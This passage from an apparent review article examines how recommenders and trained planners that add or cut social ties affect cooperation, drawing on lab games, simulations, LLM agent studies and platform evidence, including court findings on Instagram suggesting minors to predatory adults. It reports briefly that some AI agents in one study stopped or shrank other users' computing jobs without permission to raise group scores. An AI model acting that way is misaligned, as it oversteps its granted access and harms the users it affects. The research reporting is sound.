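| System | Deliberately connects defectors to cooperators | Deliberately separates defectors from each other | Cooperation |
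|---|---|---|---|
| Introducing bots | Yes | No | Fell |
| Cutting bots | No | Yes | Rose |
| Clustering planner | No | No | Fell slowly |
| Trained planner | Yes, mostly early | Yes | Rose |

Cooperation rose under the two systems that broke up groups of defectors and fell under the two that didn't. Four systems are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differed in other ways. No one has tested this by changing only how a system treats ties between defectors.

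The size of defectors' neighbourhoods also suggests that the two successful approaches may have had more in common than the labels "exclusion" and "encouragement" imply. A defector who lost most ties because of the cutting bots still had the bot as a neighbour, and the bot always cooperated. This is an extreme version of the small, cooperative neighbourhoods that the trained planner created. The introducing bots, by contrast, made neighbourhoods larger without removing anyone.

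The number of suggestions probably mattered less. The bots and the computer together offered about 22 changes per round, while the trained planner offered 35. But the cutting bots succeeded with 22, and the random planner offered 36 and failed to stop the decline. Offering more suggestions did let the trained planner introduce people and repair neighbourhoods in the same round, which bots with one suggestion each could not do.

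Timing is harder to judge, because the two successful systems that changed their advice did so in opposite directions. Shirado and Christakis's single bot began by steering people away from defectors and made most of its introductions late in the game. The trained planner made many introductions between cooperators and defectors early and became stricter later. However, the single bot introduced cooperators only to people who had just cooperated, and the trained planner also introduced cooperators to each other throughout the game. The two systems therefore differed mainly in how early they steered people away from defectors.

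There is an argument for the planner being lenient at first and stricter later. Someone who defects at the start may be cautious or confused, and a few cooperating neighbours may be enough to change their mind. Someone who still defects in round twelve, after many rounds with cooperating neighbours, is less likely to respond and keeps costing those neighbours money. By the last round, the encouragement planner recommended cutting nearly three quarters of the ties between cooperators and defectors, so its policy became close to ostracism. In a longer game, defectors might learn to exploit the early leniency, or the planner might end up excluding the most persistent ones.

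### When exclusion works

Economists and psychologists have studied exclusion directly, in groups that could vote members out. In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) had 128 Brown University students play in groups of sixteen for fifteen rounds. Each round, members received ten experimental dollars, worth about 35 US cents, and chose how much to put into a common fund. Every experimental dollar in the fund paid 20 experimental cents to each member, including the contributor.

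Without expulsion, members' average contributions fell from 67% of their money to 8% by the last round. In the other version, members saw what everyone had contributed and could vote people out. Anyone who received votes from at least half of the group moved permanently to a second group, where members received half as much money each round. In this version, contributions began at 83% or more and rose to between 90% and 100%.

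The groups expelled few people, with averages ranging from 1.25 to 4.5 across sets of games. The lowest average was in a set whose players had already played one game with expulsion. Contributions were higher even in the first round, before anyone had voted. Members who received some votes, but too few to expel them, usually contributed more in the next round, so the votes also served as a warning to low contributors. Everyone expelled was either the lowest contributor or the second lowest in a round when the lowest was also expelled.

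The expelled members mostly stopped contributing. Each member received 20 cents for every dollar contributed, so contributions created a gain only in a group of more than five, and the second group never became large enough. The threat of expulsion gave people still in the main group a reason to contribute, but it had no such effect on those already expelled. Even so, Cinyabuguma and colleagues found that average earnings, including those of the expelled members, were higher than without expulsion.

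Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied a milder form of exclusion. In their experiment, 216 people played in groups of four, with new partners every round. Players could keep ten points or contribute some to a fund that the computer doubled and shared equally. In one version, players could send a note about a recent partner to that person's next group. In another, the next group could also vote to exclude one person for a single round.

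Over six rounds, players contributed an average of 17.5 points out of 60 in the basic game, 29.8 with gossip, and 42.9 with both gossip and exclusion. The last average includes zeros for excluded players, who sat out 15% of the time. Contributions declined in the first two versions and rose in the third.

After returning, excluded players contributed an average of 2.9 points more than before, while others raised their contributions by only 0.3. Some of this increase may have happened anyway, because people who have just given unusually little tend to give more next time. But the returning players often contributed about as much as everyone else, and unlike the expelled students, they came back to groups where most people were cooperating.

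Exclusion lowered players' earnings in the early rounds because a group of three had fewer contributors and the computer multiplied their fund by 1.5 instead of 2. Individual earnings in this version became the highest of the three versions only in round 5, and group earnings only in round 6. A group that expected to play only three or four rounds would have done better without exclusion.

Together, these experiments suggest that exclusion works best when people can anticipate it and avoid it by cooperating, or can return to a cooperative group afterwards. A system that privately advises a defector's neighbours, one at a time, to cut ties doesn't clearly provide either opportunity. The defector may not know why the ties disappeared or how to regain them. If the system then leaves defectors connected only to one another, as the clustering planner tended to, they are in much the same position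 as the expelled students, who no longer gained by contributing.

A planner might do better if it warned people that their ties were at risk and explained why. It would need accurate information, since Feinberg and colleagues' players had notes from people who had seen the behaviour themselves, and Cinyabuguma and colleagues' players could see everyone's record. No one has tested such warnings with a planner that rearranges ties.

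Threats also stop working when they end. In Cinyabuguma and colleagues' last round, when members could no longer vote anyone out, contributions fell sharply. The drop was much smaller in other experiments that grouped cooperators together or let people talk. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suspect that constant fear of expulsion had kept members from learning to trust one another. *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, which extends their experiment, also found that people respond to threats they still face. Players could vote to expel others only after round 5, and adding a vote on punishment after round 10 raised contributions before that second vote.

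The trained planner relied less on fear, so its effects might last longer. But they might also disappear once defectors stopped receiving introductions and cooperators had to find one another on their own. McKee and colleagues ran the planner until the end of every game, so they didn't test what groups would do after it was switched off.

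## Simulations of planners, recommenders and artificial populations

Like McKee and colleagues, Koster and colleagues trained their resource-allocating planner on simulated players, because people could not have played enough games. Koster's team had records of 537 games between people, while training used 128 million simulated games, in 500,000 updates of 256 games each. Simulation also lets researchers run the same network with and without a recommender, which no platform can do with its real users.

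A planner trained on simulated people may adapt to flaws in the simulation. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) warn in *Deep mechanism design*, a review of planners trained this way, that the validity of the results depends on how plausible the model is and how reliably it fits the data. A small error in the model can have a large effect, because training favours whatever earns the most reward, including strategies that work only because of the error. For example, McKee and colleagues' simulated players accepted suggestions at the same rate however bad the advice was, which real people might not do.

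### Agents that learn to cut ties

McKee and colleagues' simulated players reproduced habits that people already had. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) started with agents that had no habits, to find out whether ostracism leads to cooperation or the reverse. They define ostracism as keeping ties to cooperators and cutting ties to defectors.

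Two agents play 200,000 games of ten rounds each. If both cooperate, each earns one point. A lone defector earns two and a lone cooperator loses one, which gives the same benefit-to-cost ratio of 2 as the laboratory games. Each agent uses one neural network to choose whether to cooperate and another to choose whether to keep the tie. The tie exists only when both agents choose it, and neither earns anything without it.

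To separate cause from effect, Ueshima and colleagues fixed part of one agent's behaviour and let everything else develop through learning. They repeated each version fifteen times.

| One agent's fixed rule | No rewiring | Rewiring every second round | Rewiring every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |
| Always cooperate | Collapsed | Collapsed | Cooperation emerged |
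| Tit-for-tat | Usually emerged | Emerged more slowly | Emerged fastest |
| Ostracise defectors | No cooperation | No cooperation | No cooperation |

An agent that always cooperated was easy to exploit unless it could cut the tie in any round. When it could, it learned to seek a tie 63% of the time with a partner who had just cooperated and 40% of the time with one who had just defected. Cooperation fell about halfway through training but then recovered.

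In the last row, one agent followed the ostracism rule from the start but was free to learn whether to cooperate, and it learned to defect. Its ostracism probably had no effect because a defector gains nothing from a tie to another defector and a cooperator loses a point from one, so neither has a reason to fear losing the tie. Ueshima and colleagues conclude that cooperation has to come first. Agents then learn to ostracise defectors, which protects the existing cooperation.

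This fits the tipping point in Pacheco and colleagues' model. It also fits the laboratory groups that a planner or bots helped, where about two thirds of the players cooperated before anyone had cut a tie. It gives reason to doubt that cutting ties could increase cooperation in a group where almost everyone defects. But with only two agents, someone who loses a tie has no other partner, and someone who cooperates cannot attract a better one. The simulation therefore leaves out the competition for partners that might lead a defector to cooperate in a larger group.

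When Ueshima and colleagues had the agents make and cut ties at random instead of learning how to rewire, the agents had a tie only about a quarter of the time. They cooperated even less than agents that could not rewire at all. Shirado and Christakis's players, who could turn down random offers, did much better.

### Simulated platforms

Simulations of people recommenders usually leave out cooperation and ask how suggestions change the network itself, on which cooperation partly depends.

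*Delayed and Indirect Impacts of Link Recommendations* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) simulates a network in which five newcomers join at every step and make ties with strangers, then with friends of friends. While the recommender is on, it also suggests new ties to everyone already in the network, who accept half the time. One version of the recommender suggests random friends of friends, and another suggests people with similar characteristics.

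Friend-of-friend suggestions at first made the number of ties per person more equal, because they favoured popular people less than the other ways of meeting did. Inequality rose sharply after the recommender stopped, because people who were present while it was running had gained many extra ties and newcomers had no such help. As the network grew, these well-connected early members became a smaller and smaller minority.

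The later rise in inequality was much smaller when people who accepted a suggestion dropped one of their existing ties. Whether suggested ties add to people's existing ones or replace them may therefore matter more than how the system chooses its suggestions. McKee and colleagues' planner suggested about as many cuts as new ties, so it is closer to the version in which inequality rose less.

The recommender's influence also lasted because the ties it created led to others. Suppose it introduces Ann to Ben. A newcomer who befriends Ben can now meet Ann as a friend of a friend, even though the recommender never suggested that tie. The proportion of friend-of-friend ties that arose this way stayed constant after the recommender stopped. A group that turned off its planner might likewise keep some of the network the planner had built, though this model can't show whether people would continue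 to cooperate in it.

Zhang and colleagues used the same simulations to check how researchers measure such effects. Before-and-after comparisons of the network roughly doubled the apparent effect of friend-of-friend suggestions on clustering, the tendency of a person's friends to know one another. They also made the similarity-based recommender appear to reduce clustering, when it had actually slowed a decline that was happening anyway. Giving suggestions to only half of the users was not reliable either, because their new ties also changed the network around everyone else.

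A recommender's start time may also matter. Koley and Digrajkar (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Recommendation-Network Co-evolution in Social Platforms*, simulated 100 users for 50 steps. Their recommender suggests posts, and users may then follow the people who wrote them. When it started at step 40 instead of step 10, clustering ended at 0.24 instead of 0.27, and users saw about 9% more varied content. Koley and Digrajkar suggest that early recommendations connect similar people before they have had time to meet anyone different.

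Starting recommendations late instead of early reduced clustering by 10% with the neural-network recommender and by 9% with a simple similarity ranking. Koley and Digrajkar conclude that timing shapes the network more than the choice of algorithm does. This conclusion is somewhat too strong, because both algorithms favour similar content, and a recommender that chose posts at random increased clustering less than either. The late group also received recommendations for only ten steps, compared with forty for the early group, so part of the difference may come from the amount of exposure instead of its timing. The effect shrank to 6% with 5,000 users and was no longer statistically significant with 10,000.

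Koley and Digrajkar compared their model with samples from Bluesky, a real social network whose data they had not used to set the parameters. For networks of 500 users, the model's clustering and several other measures came within about 6% of the Bluesky samples. But a model can match a network's structure and still wrongly predict how the network would respond if the recommender started a month later.

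Recommenders can also divide a network into separate parts. *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) models users who repeatedly accept one suggested tie, drop a random old one, and then adjust their opinions towards those of their neighbours. With random suggestions, everyone ends up on the same side of an issue, so any lasting division must come from how the recommender chooses ties.

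Strong recommendations based on shared opinions produced two groups of similar size with no contact between them. Strong recommendations based on shared friends produced one large group and many small, isolated ones. Relying mainly on shared opinions, with a little weight given to shared friends, kept the two sides connected and produced the most moderate mixture of opinions. A planner that matches cooperators with other cooperators resembles the opinion-based recommender and might also divide a group if it did nothing else. But every user in this model accepts every suggestion, which makes the recommender far more powerful than any planner tested on people.

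The effects on minorities depend on who already has ties to whom. Ferrara, Espin-Noboa and colleagues (2022), in *Link recommendations*, applied five recommenders repeatedly to artificial networks with a majority and a minority. All but one tended to suggest people who were already popular. The recommenders could make the minority less visible, especially when members of each group preferred ties to the other group. Zhang and colleagues found that, in a network where the minority kept more to itself than the majority did, friend-of-friend suggestions gave the majority more visibility, while similarity-based suggestions favoured the minority. A recommender can therefore favour one group without using group membership. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, attributes this kind of inequality to the interaction between the network and the system's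 objective, not just to biased data.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Language models make it easier to populate a simulation, since researchers can describe the game in words instead of fitting a rule to human data. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* used the familiar stakes of five and ten cents. Eight agents started with a dollar each and played sixteen rounds, and they could make or cut ties after every round. All of them ran on small, freely available models that are now old.

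| Model used for all eight agents | Cooperation across three starting networks |
|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 86–100% |
| Gemma 3 | 19–76% |
| Phi-3 | 32–43% |

These differences are large enough that the choice of model matters. A planner trained on Mistral agents would have nothing to improve, while one trained on Phi-3 agents would face mostly defectors.

The wording of the instructions mattered almost as much. Agents with neutral instructions cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 93% for agents told to maximise the group's wealth. Agents told to maximise their own wealth cooperated 89% of the time, although defecting pays more in any single round. These agents may have cooperated to keep partners for later rounds, or the models may have associated the added words with cooperation. The cooperation rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

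The study attributes higher cooperation to random starting networks, but the lower cost of cooperating in them may be a simpler explanation. In the groups that mixed all four models, the random networks began with an average of 2.5 ties per agent, compared with 3.5 and 6.25 in the other two types. Cooperating in the first round therefore cost an average of about 13 cents in the random networks and 31 cents in the densest ones. Overall cooperation fell as this cost rose, from 76% in the random networks to 70% in the middle type and 66% in the densest. The study reports how many ties the agents formed but not how strongly they preferred cooperators, which a planner's designer would most need to know.

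Copies of one model also tend to act alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents had to divide themselves between two services, and could complete all eight jobs only if at least six chose the first service and at least two chose the second. If each agent chooses the first service two thirds of the time, about six will choose it when they decide independently, but when they all decide alike, one service gets nobody. With two of the models, groups did markedly better when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same one, although the agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases.

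Given the same information, people may vary much more than AI agents. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) gave both groups the same warning about other drivers. Of 240 people, 129 had average travel times below 60 minutes, but no agent did. In a cooperation game, eight copies of one model might all cut ties with the same defector in the same round, while eight people would probably disagree about whether to give that player another chance.

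### One coordinator or many personal agents

Language models can also be the population being studied, since people increasingly let these models act for them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether a group does better with one coordinator for everyone or a separate agent for each person. In its 77 scenarios, researchers shared a computing budget, programmers a code-merging queue, patients a clinic's calendar, and other people a food order or a booking. The tasks were artificial, but the agents ran on recent commercial models, so they were not simulating another population.

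Separate agents did worse in all four settings. The next table gives the results for Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, in the three settings where the best fixes had comparable scores. Each score is a percentage of the best possible outcome, except for the clinic, where it is the percentage of urgent cases in which the patient was seen on time and anyone displaced got a new appointment.

| Shared resource | One coordinator | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents with the best fix |
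|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
| Code-merging queue | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 95% |

These are mostly failures of coordination rather than social dilemmas, and little of this looks like free riding. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the shared orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The agent that completed the order was almost always sent the request, but the message reached it before it paid in only 47–67% of cases.

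The fixes that Paliskara and colleagues tried support this. For the computing budget, they added a lead agent that directed the others and ranked jobs by value. At the clinic, they told every agent to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from other callers. For orders and bookings, they blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed cases, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without this change. People could therefore keep their own agents and still get most of the benefits of a coordinator, if someone set the rules.

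The study also illustrates that a group's total score can be a poor measure of how its members fare. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other users' computing jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Runs with this interference usually had higher total scores. Opus 5 never interfered in this way, and it spread the results more evenly among users.

None of these agents could choose whom to deal with, so the study doesn't test rewiring. But if personal agents come to manage people's contacts, a planner will send its suggestions to those agents, and its designers will need to know how agents respond as well as how people do.

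### Do simulated gains carry over to people?

Koster and colleagues provide the most thorough check, because they used simulated players to predict what real players would do and then ran the games with real players. Four players depend on a common pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner divides resources from the pool among them, and each player decides how much to return. Returned resources grow by 40%, so the pool lasts if everyone returns about 71% of what they receive. A player who returns less earns more in that round but shrinks the pool for everyone.

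Equal sharing of the pool rewarded free riders, and only 5% of games under that rule lasted all 40 rounds. Sharing it in proportion to what each player had returned kept 60% of games going, but never with all four players, because anyone who returned nothing received nothing from then on. The trained planner kept 65% of games going, and all four players were still taking part in more than half of these. It typically cut off free riders for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. Players earned far more under the planner than under any of the fixed rules, and their earnings were much more equal than under proportional sharing.

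The simulations had predicted these results closely. Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule to imitate the planner: share in proportion to returns while the pool is low, and equally once it is nearly full. This was a harder test of the simulated players, because their training data contained no games played under the rule. The simulations predicted that the rule would do about as well as the planner, and real people earned similar amounts under both.

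In a later comparison, a retrained planner earned somewhat more than the simple rule, but players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and would have preferred to play with it again. Simulations could not have shown this, because the simulated players only output how much to return. The preference may be partly due to the instructions, which explained how the simple rule worked but gave only the planner's goal.

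The planner's advantage persisted as players gained experience. When groups played three games in a row, their earnings rose from the first game to the third under the planner and fell under proportional sharing.

This success depended on favourable conditions. The simulated players had been trained on data from people who played the same game under many different rules, including 234 games with an early version of the planner, and the new participants were recruited through the same website. Koster and colleagues' results therefore support using simulated players to predict the effects of a new rule in a familiar game, but provide little evidence about a different game or a group of people who know one another. The simulations also predicted that games under the planner would last 271 rounds on average, which could not be tested in 40-round games.

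McKee and colleagues' planner for social ties also worked on real people, so simulated gains have now carried over in two cases, both from Google DeepMind. The other simulations support narrower conclusions, such as that before-and-after comparisons can mislead or that ostracism need not produce cooperation, since a single counterexample is enough to show either. To estimate the size of an effect in a real community, researchers would need data on how its members respond to suggestions, and then a test on members whose behaviour was not used to build the simulation.

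## What people recommenders have done to real networks

Companies have been suggesting new ties to people on real networks far larger than any simulation for well over a decade. Twitter launched its "Who to Follow" recommender in the summer of 2010. According to *WTF*, an account of the system by Twitter engineers Gupta, Goel and colleagues, the site had 200 million users by early 2013 and the recommender was creating millions of ties a day. Twitter built it to keep users active and attract more of them. Without suggestions, people had to find interesting accounts by themselves.

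### How a people recommender chooses

Two hundred million users form about 20 million billion possible pairs, too many to score one by one. A recommender therefore starts by collecting a limited number of candidates for each user, mostly friends of friends. If Ann follows Ben and Ben follows Carla, then Carla is a candidate for Ann, and she is a stronger candidate if other people Ann follows also follow her. To find the strongest candidates, a program can simulate many two-step random walks from Ann and count how often they end at each person.

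Twitter's engineers made this fast by keeping the whole network in the memory of a single computer. By August 2012 the network had more than 20 billion ties between active users. Gupta and colleagues report that each tie took five bytes, so the network needed about 100 gigabytes, which fitted on one of their larger servers. It was therefore already practical for a platform to view a whole network at once, as a social planner has to.

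Instagram also draws candidates from popular accounts in the user's region and from topics the user has recently engaged with, according to Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system*, a description last updated in March 2025. It then predicts how likely the user is to follow each account, whether the account will follow back, and whether the user will later visit its profile. These predictions are based on signals including the number of mutual friends and how long the suggested account has followed the user.

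LinkedIn, a network for professional contacts, has combined three weighted predictions in its "People You May Know" recommender: whether the user will send an invitation, whether the other person will accept it, and how much the two will then engage with each other. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the score is the weighted sum of the three.

| Candidate | Will invite | Will accept | Will engage | Score with equal weights | Score with engagement counted twice |
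|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Former colleague | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Person at another company | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Changing just one weight reverses the order of the two candidates. Across millions of users, such a change can alter the kinds of ties people form. LinkedIn could in principle add a fourth prediction, of whether two people would help each other, if it had records of such help.

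### Twitter before and after "Who to Follow"

Twitter introduced its recommender to all users within about a week, starting on July 30, 2010, and released no other major product at the time. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) used this abrupt start to estimate the recommender's effect. Counting clicks on the recommender's "Follow" button would have been misleading, because some users would have followed the same accounts anyway, and others may have noticed a suggestion and acted on it later.

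Users formed an average of 7.7 million new ties a day in the four weeks before the launch and 9.5 million a day in the four weeks after it. Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. Daily growth rose by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers, compared with 20% overall and 50% for accounts with more than 100,000 followers.

The share of new ties that went to accounts with more than 10,000 followers rose from 25% to 29%. Given the daily totals, this means that nearly half of the additional 1.8 million ties a day went to these accounts. The share of new ties that eventually became mutual fell from 38% to 36%, which implies that only about a quarter of the additional ties did. Both estimates are rough because the percentages are rounded and don't all cover the same weeks, but they suggest that the recommender mostly gave people larger audiences and created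 fewer of the two-way relationships that the cooperation game represents.

The median number of contacts that two people already shared when they connected also rose, from five to seven. This might help cooperation, because people with mutual acquaintances can hear about each other's behavior, but Su and colleagues had no data on whether the people who connected treated each other any better.

### Why popular accounts gained most

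A recommender that suggests friends of friends favors popular accounts, because an account with 1,000 followers can be reached through 1,000 people and an account with ten followers through only ten. Su and colleagues prove that, in a random network, the chance that a two-step walk ends at a given account is almost exactly its number of followers divided by the total number of ties. The second step is practically a random choice among all the ties in the network, so an account with twice as many followers is suggested about twice as often.

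This alone doesn't explain the 50% gain. If the recommender suggests accounts in proportion to their followers, and users accept the suggestions equally often, every account gains the same extra percentage of followers each day. The difference came from how slowly popular accounts had been growing before. Accounts with more than a million followers had been adding about 0.1% a day, and accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers about 0.3%. The next table shows what happens if the recommender adds 0.05 percentage points to both rates, an illustrative figure from Su and colleagues.

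| Followers | Daily growth before | Daily growth after | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.35% | 17% |
| More than a million | 0.10% | 0.15% | 50% |

These gains are close to the observed ones. Popular accounts may grow slowly because their followers tend to know the same people, so each follower connects the account to fewer new people. An account with 1,000 followers typically had about a million followers of followers, whereas an account with a million had only about ten million.

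Users' own preferences added to the effect. In data from October 2015, the most popular accounts appeared in fewer suggestions per follower than other accounts did, probably because Twitter had ranked them lower to increase variety. But users accepted suggestions of these accounts more than three times as often as average. A planner meant to spread ties evenly therefore has to consider how likely people are to accept each suggestion, as well as how often it suggests each person.

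Another difference is that cooperators in the laboratory game pay for every tie, while a Twitter user can reach a million followers with the same post that reaches ten.

Su and colleagues point out that some of the new ties would have formed later without the recommender. Before-and-after comparisons can also exaggerate a recommender's effects, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' simulations. But a sudden jump in the week of the launch is harder to dismiss than a gradual change, and an earlier experiment on IBM's internal social network had a similar result. Researchers split users into groups of about 600 and gave each group a different recommender. The friend-of-friend version favoured popular people disproportionately.

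### Diverse contacts and users who stay

Several studies had found that people are more active on a platform if their contacts come from separate circles, such as family, work and a sports club. If diverse contacts cause people to stay, a recommender could keep more users by suggesting people from different circles. Su, Kamath and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks* (2019), using a sample of 4.2 million people who had joined in 2016.

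They measured the similarity of two accounts as the number of shared followers divided by the square root of the product of the two follower counts. For example, two accounts with 100 followers each, eight of them shared, have a similarity of 8/100 = 0.08.

For each new user, the team sorted the candidates into clusters of similar accounts. About 500,000 users had enough candidates in at least three clusters, and the team randomly assigned them to four groups. One group got the usual suggestions. In the other three, the first twenty suggestions came from one, two, or three clusters, respectively. The team then measured whether users visited Twitter at least once between 90 and 120 days after joining.

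In the wider population, users with more diverse contacts were more likely to stay, as in the earlier studies, but in the experiment diversity had no detectable effect on retention. It also had no significant effect on how often people posted or liked posts. The difference in retention between the least and most diverse groups could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% of the average rate in one direction to 7% in the other, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

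The result also depends on only about 2% of each group, or roughly 2,500 users, who followed exactly the twenty suggested accounts. Their contacts differed as planned, with an average similarity of 0.084 in the single-cluster group and 0.051 in the three-cluster group. But among users who followed thirty accounts, diversity was about the same in every group, because they had added accounts of their own choosing. People who accept every suggestion may be unusual, and a recommender has less control over the networks of people who don't.

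The experiment still suggests that copying the structure of a successful network may not reproduce its success. People who form diverse networks seem to stay for reasons other than that diversity. McKee and colleagues' neutral planner, which copied only the number of ties in successful groups, failed in a similar way.

### LinkedIn and the strength of weak ties

LinkedIn has run much larger experiments, randomly assigning more than four million users to different versions of "People You May Know" in 2015 and more than sixteen million in 2019. Some versions led people to form more ties with close contacts, and others more ties with distant ones. During the 2019 experiments, users formed about two billion ties, made more than 70 million job applications and found 600,000 new jobs. These totals include everything users did in that period, most of which would have happened anyway. LinkedIn didn't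 announce the experiments in advance, which later led to a dispute over consent.

Researchers from LinkedIn and three American universities used the data to test an old theory in sociology, that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because close friends tend to hear the same news. Comparing users who have many acquaintances with users who have few can't show whether the theory is right, because people may make more acquaintances when they are looking for a job, and sociable or ambitious people may be better at both making acquaintances and finding work.

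The researchers therefore used instrumental variables, which count only the differences in ties that come from the random assignment. Suppose that 100,000 users with one version form 20,000 more weak ties than 100,000 users with another version, and the same number of strong ties. If the first group also makes 40 more job moves, then each extra weak tie produced 40/20,000 = 0.002 moves, or one for every 500 ties. This calculation assumes that the versions affect job moves only through ties, which is plausible because LinkedIn left its job recommendations and job search unchanged.

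The researchers counted a job move as made through a tie if a person joined a company at least a year after a contact had reported working there, and the two had been connected for at least a year. In an ordinary comparison of users, ties with more mutual contacts were more likely to lead to a move. But when the researchers used the random assignment, the chance of a move rose with the number of mutual contacts only up to about ten, and then fell. When they instead measured tie strength by how often two people exchanged messages, the weakest ties led to the most moves and the strongest to the fewest.

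These results come from the 2015 experiment, because too little time had passed since the 2019 experiment to observe job moves. The 2019 data covered job applications. Weak ties led to more applications overall, especially in industries that used a lot of software and information technology. In industries that used little software, strong ties had the larger effect.

Passing on news of a vacancy or recommending someone to an employer is a favour that can take time or put one's reputation at risk. But the data don't show whether the contact at the company did anything. Job moves are also partly competitive, so users who received more useful ties may have gained at the expense of users who didn't, much as sorting players in the cooperation game can redistribute money without increasing the total.

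The ties that are best for finding work may not be the best for cooperation. In Allen and colleagues' models, a few strong ties help cooperation more than many acquaintances do. If people behave at all like the players in those models, a recommender designed to increase job moves could make cooperation more fragile.

### Adults and minors on Instagram

A recommender can do harm by accurately predicting what a user wants. In May 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which was suing Meta over its purchase of Instagram, presented in court an internal Meta report from June 2019 on "groomers", the company's word for accounts that behaved in predatory ways towards children. According to Bloomberg Law's *Instagram Suggested ‘Groomers’ Connect With Minors, FTC Says* (2025), minors made up 27% of the accounts that Instagram suggested to groomers, compared with 7% of those it suggested to adults in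 general. Over three months, Instagram suggested two million minors' accounts to groomers.

About 22% of the suggestions led to a follow request, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Verdicts Highlight the Role of Meta and YouTube's Design in Harm*. The institute dates this finding to 2023, but that is probably a mistake, because PYMNTS, a business news site, gives the same percentage alongside other figures from the 2019 report. The institute also says Instagram suggested the groomers to the minors, whereas Bloomberg Law says it suggested the minors to the groomers, so it is unclear which side sent the requests.

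Instagram could make such suggestions without information about a user's intentions. The *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court cites tests from June 2019 in which Meta found that users who followed minors' accounts got suggestions for similar ones. If an adult who followed several children also followed the suggested accounts, a system that predicts follows would count those suggestions as successes.

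The judge also cited a chat from October 2020, in which a Meta employee wrote that People You May Know was responsible for 80% of "violating adult/minor connections". This is only one employee's remark, and it doesn't show how many of these adults would have found children by searching instead. Still, the judge concluded that for grooming, sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) and similar abuse, suggested ties between adults and adolescents caused the most significant harm. The First Judicial District Court left WhatsApp, another Meta service, out of its orders, partly because WhatsApp doesn't recommend people.

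The court barred Meta for five years from recommending the accounts of New Mexico users under 18 to adults they aren't connected to. Adults can still search for a particular child by name, so relatives can find one another. Meta said it would appeal, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Later in August 2026, the company settled a separate case with most other states without admitting wrongdoing. The terms ABC7 San Francisco lists include a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18 and hidden like counts, but none of them covers suggested ties.

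Meta called the documents in the federal case old and out of context. It said that it began restricting recommendations for potentially suspicious adults in 2018, and that technology from 2021 keeps Instagram from recommending suspicious accounts and teenagers to each other. The 2019 figures therefore may not describe Instagram today.

The cooperation game has similar incentives, with far lower stakes. In Zhu's data, defectors who decided quickly were especially willing to accept new neighbours of any kind. A recommender that ranks people by how likely they are to accept a tie would tend to favour such players, unless it also accounted for how they treated their existing neighbours. Instagram's predictions, as Meta describes them, cover interactions between the user and the suggested account, such as follows and profile visits, but not whether either person will be glad of the tie a year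 later.

### Cooperation goes unmeasured

None of these platform studies measured whether people gave anything up to help someone else. Following someone back on Twitter is a kind of reciprocity, but it requires giving up almost nothing. LinkedIn could come closer to measuring such help by recording whether a contact at the new company had recommended the applicant. There seems to be even less evidence about newer AI services that introduce people to possible friends or romantic partners, including basic facts such as how long the relationships last.

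The platforms also tested only suggestions to add ties. The systems that raised cooperation in the laboratory recommended cutting ties, either alone or along with adding them, so the platform studies provide little evidence about the kind of advice that worked in the laboratory. Shirado and Christakis's introducing bots, the laboratory system most like a people recommender, did not raise cooperation.

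Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps. The researchers needed the companies' data, and Twitter let them publish acceptance and retention rates only relative to an average. The companies may not be looking for slow effects either. Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms who testified in the New Mexico case, said Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could measure long-run value instead. The LinkedIn researchers had to wait more than a year for job moves to appear, and habits of helping might take as long to change.

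A test of cooperation would also need a different design. The LinkedIn experiments assigned individuals to versions of the recommender, which suits individual outcomes such as a person's next job. The researchers limited the overlap between groups by counting only the ties that each user had initiated. But cooperation depends on how a person's neighbours behave, and those neighbours may have a different version. To find out whether a recommender makes a group more cooperative, a platform would have to choose communities with few ties between them, assign each whole community to one version, and record what its members do for each other.

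## Field experiments that assigned people to groups and partners

Academies, business associations and sports leagues decide who spends time with whom without a recommender system. When researchers randomise these assignments, they can follow whole groups for months, which would also be necessary to test cooperation on a platform. Most of these experiments measured grades, sales or friendships rather than cooperation, but the participants had more at stake than a few dollars.

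### Squadrons designed to help weaker students

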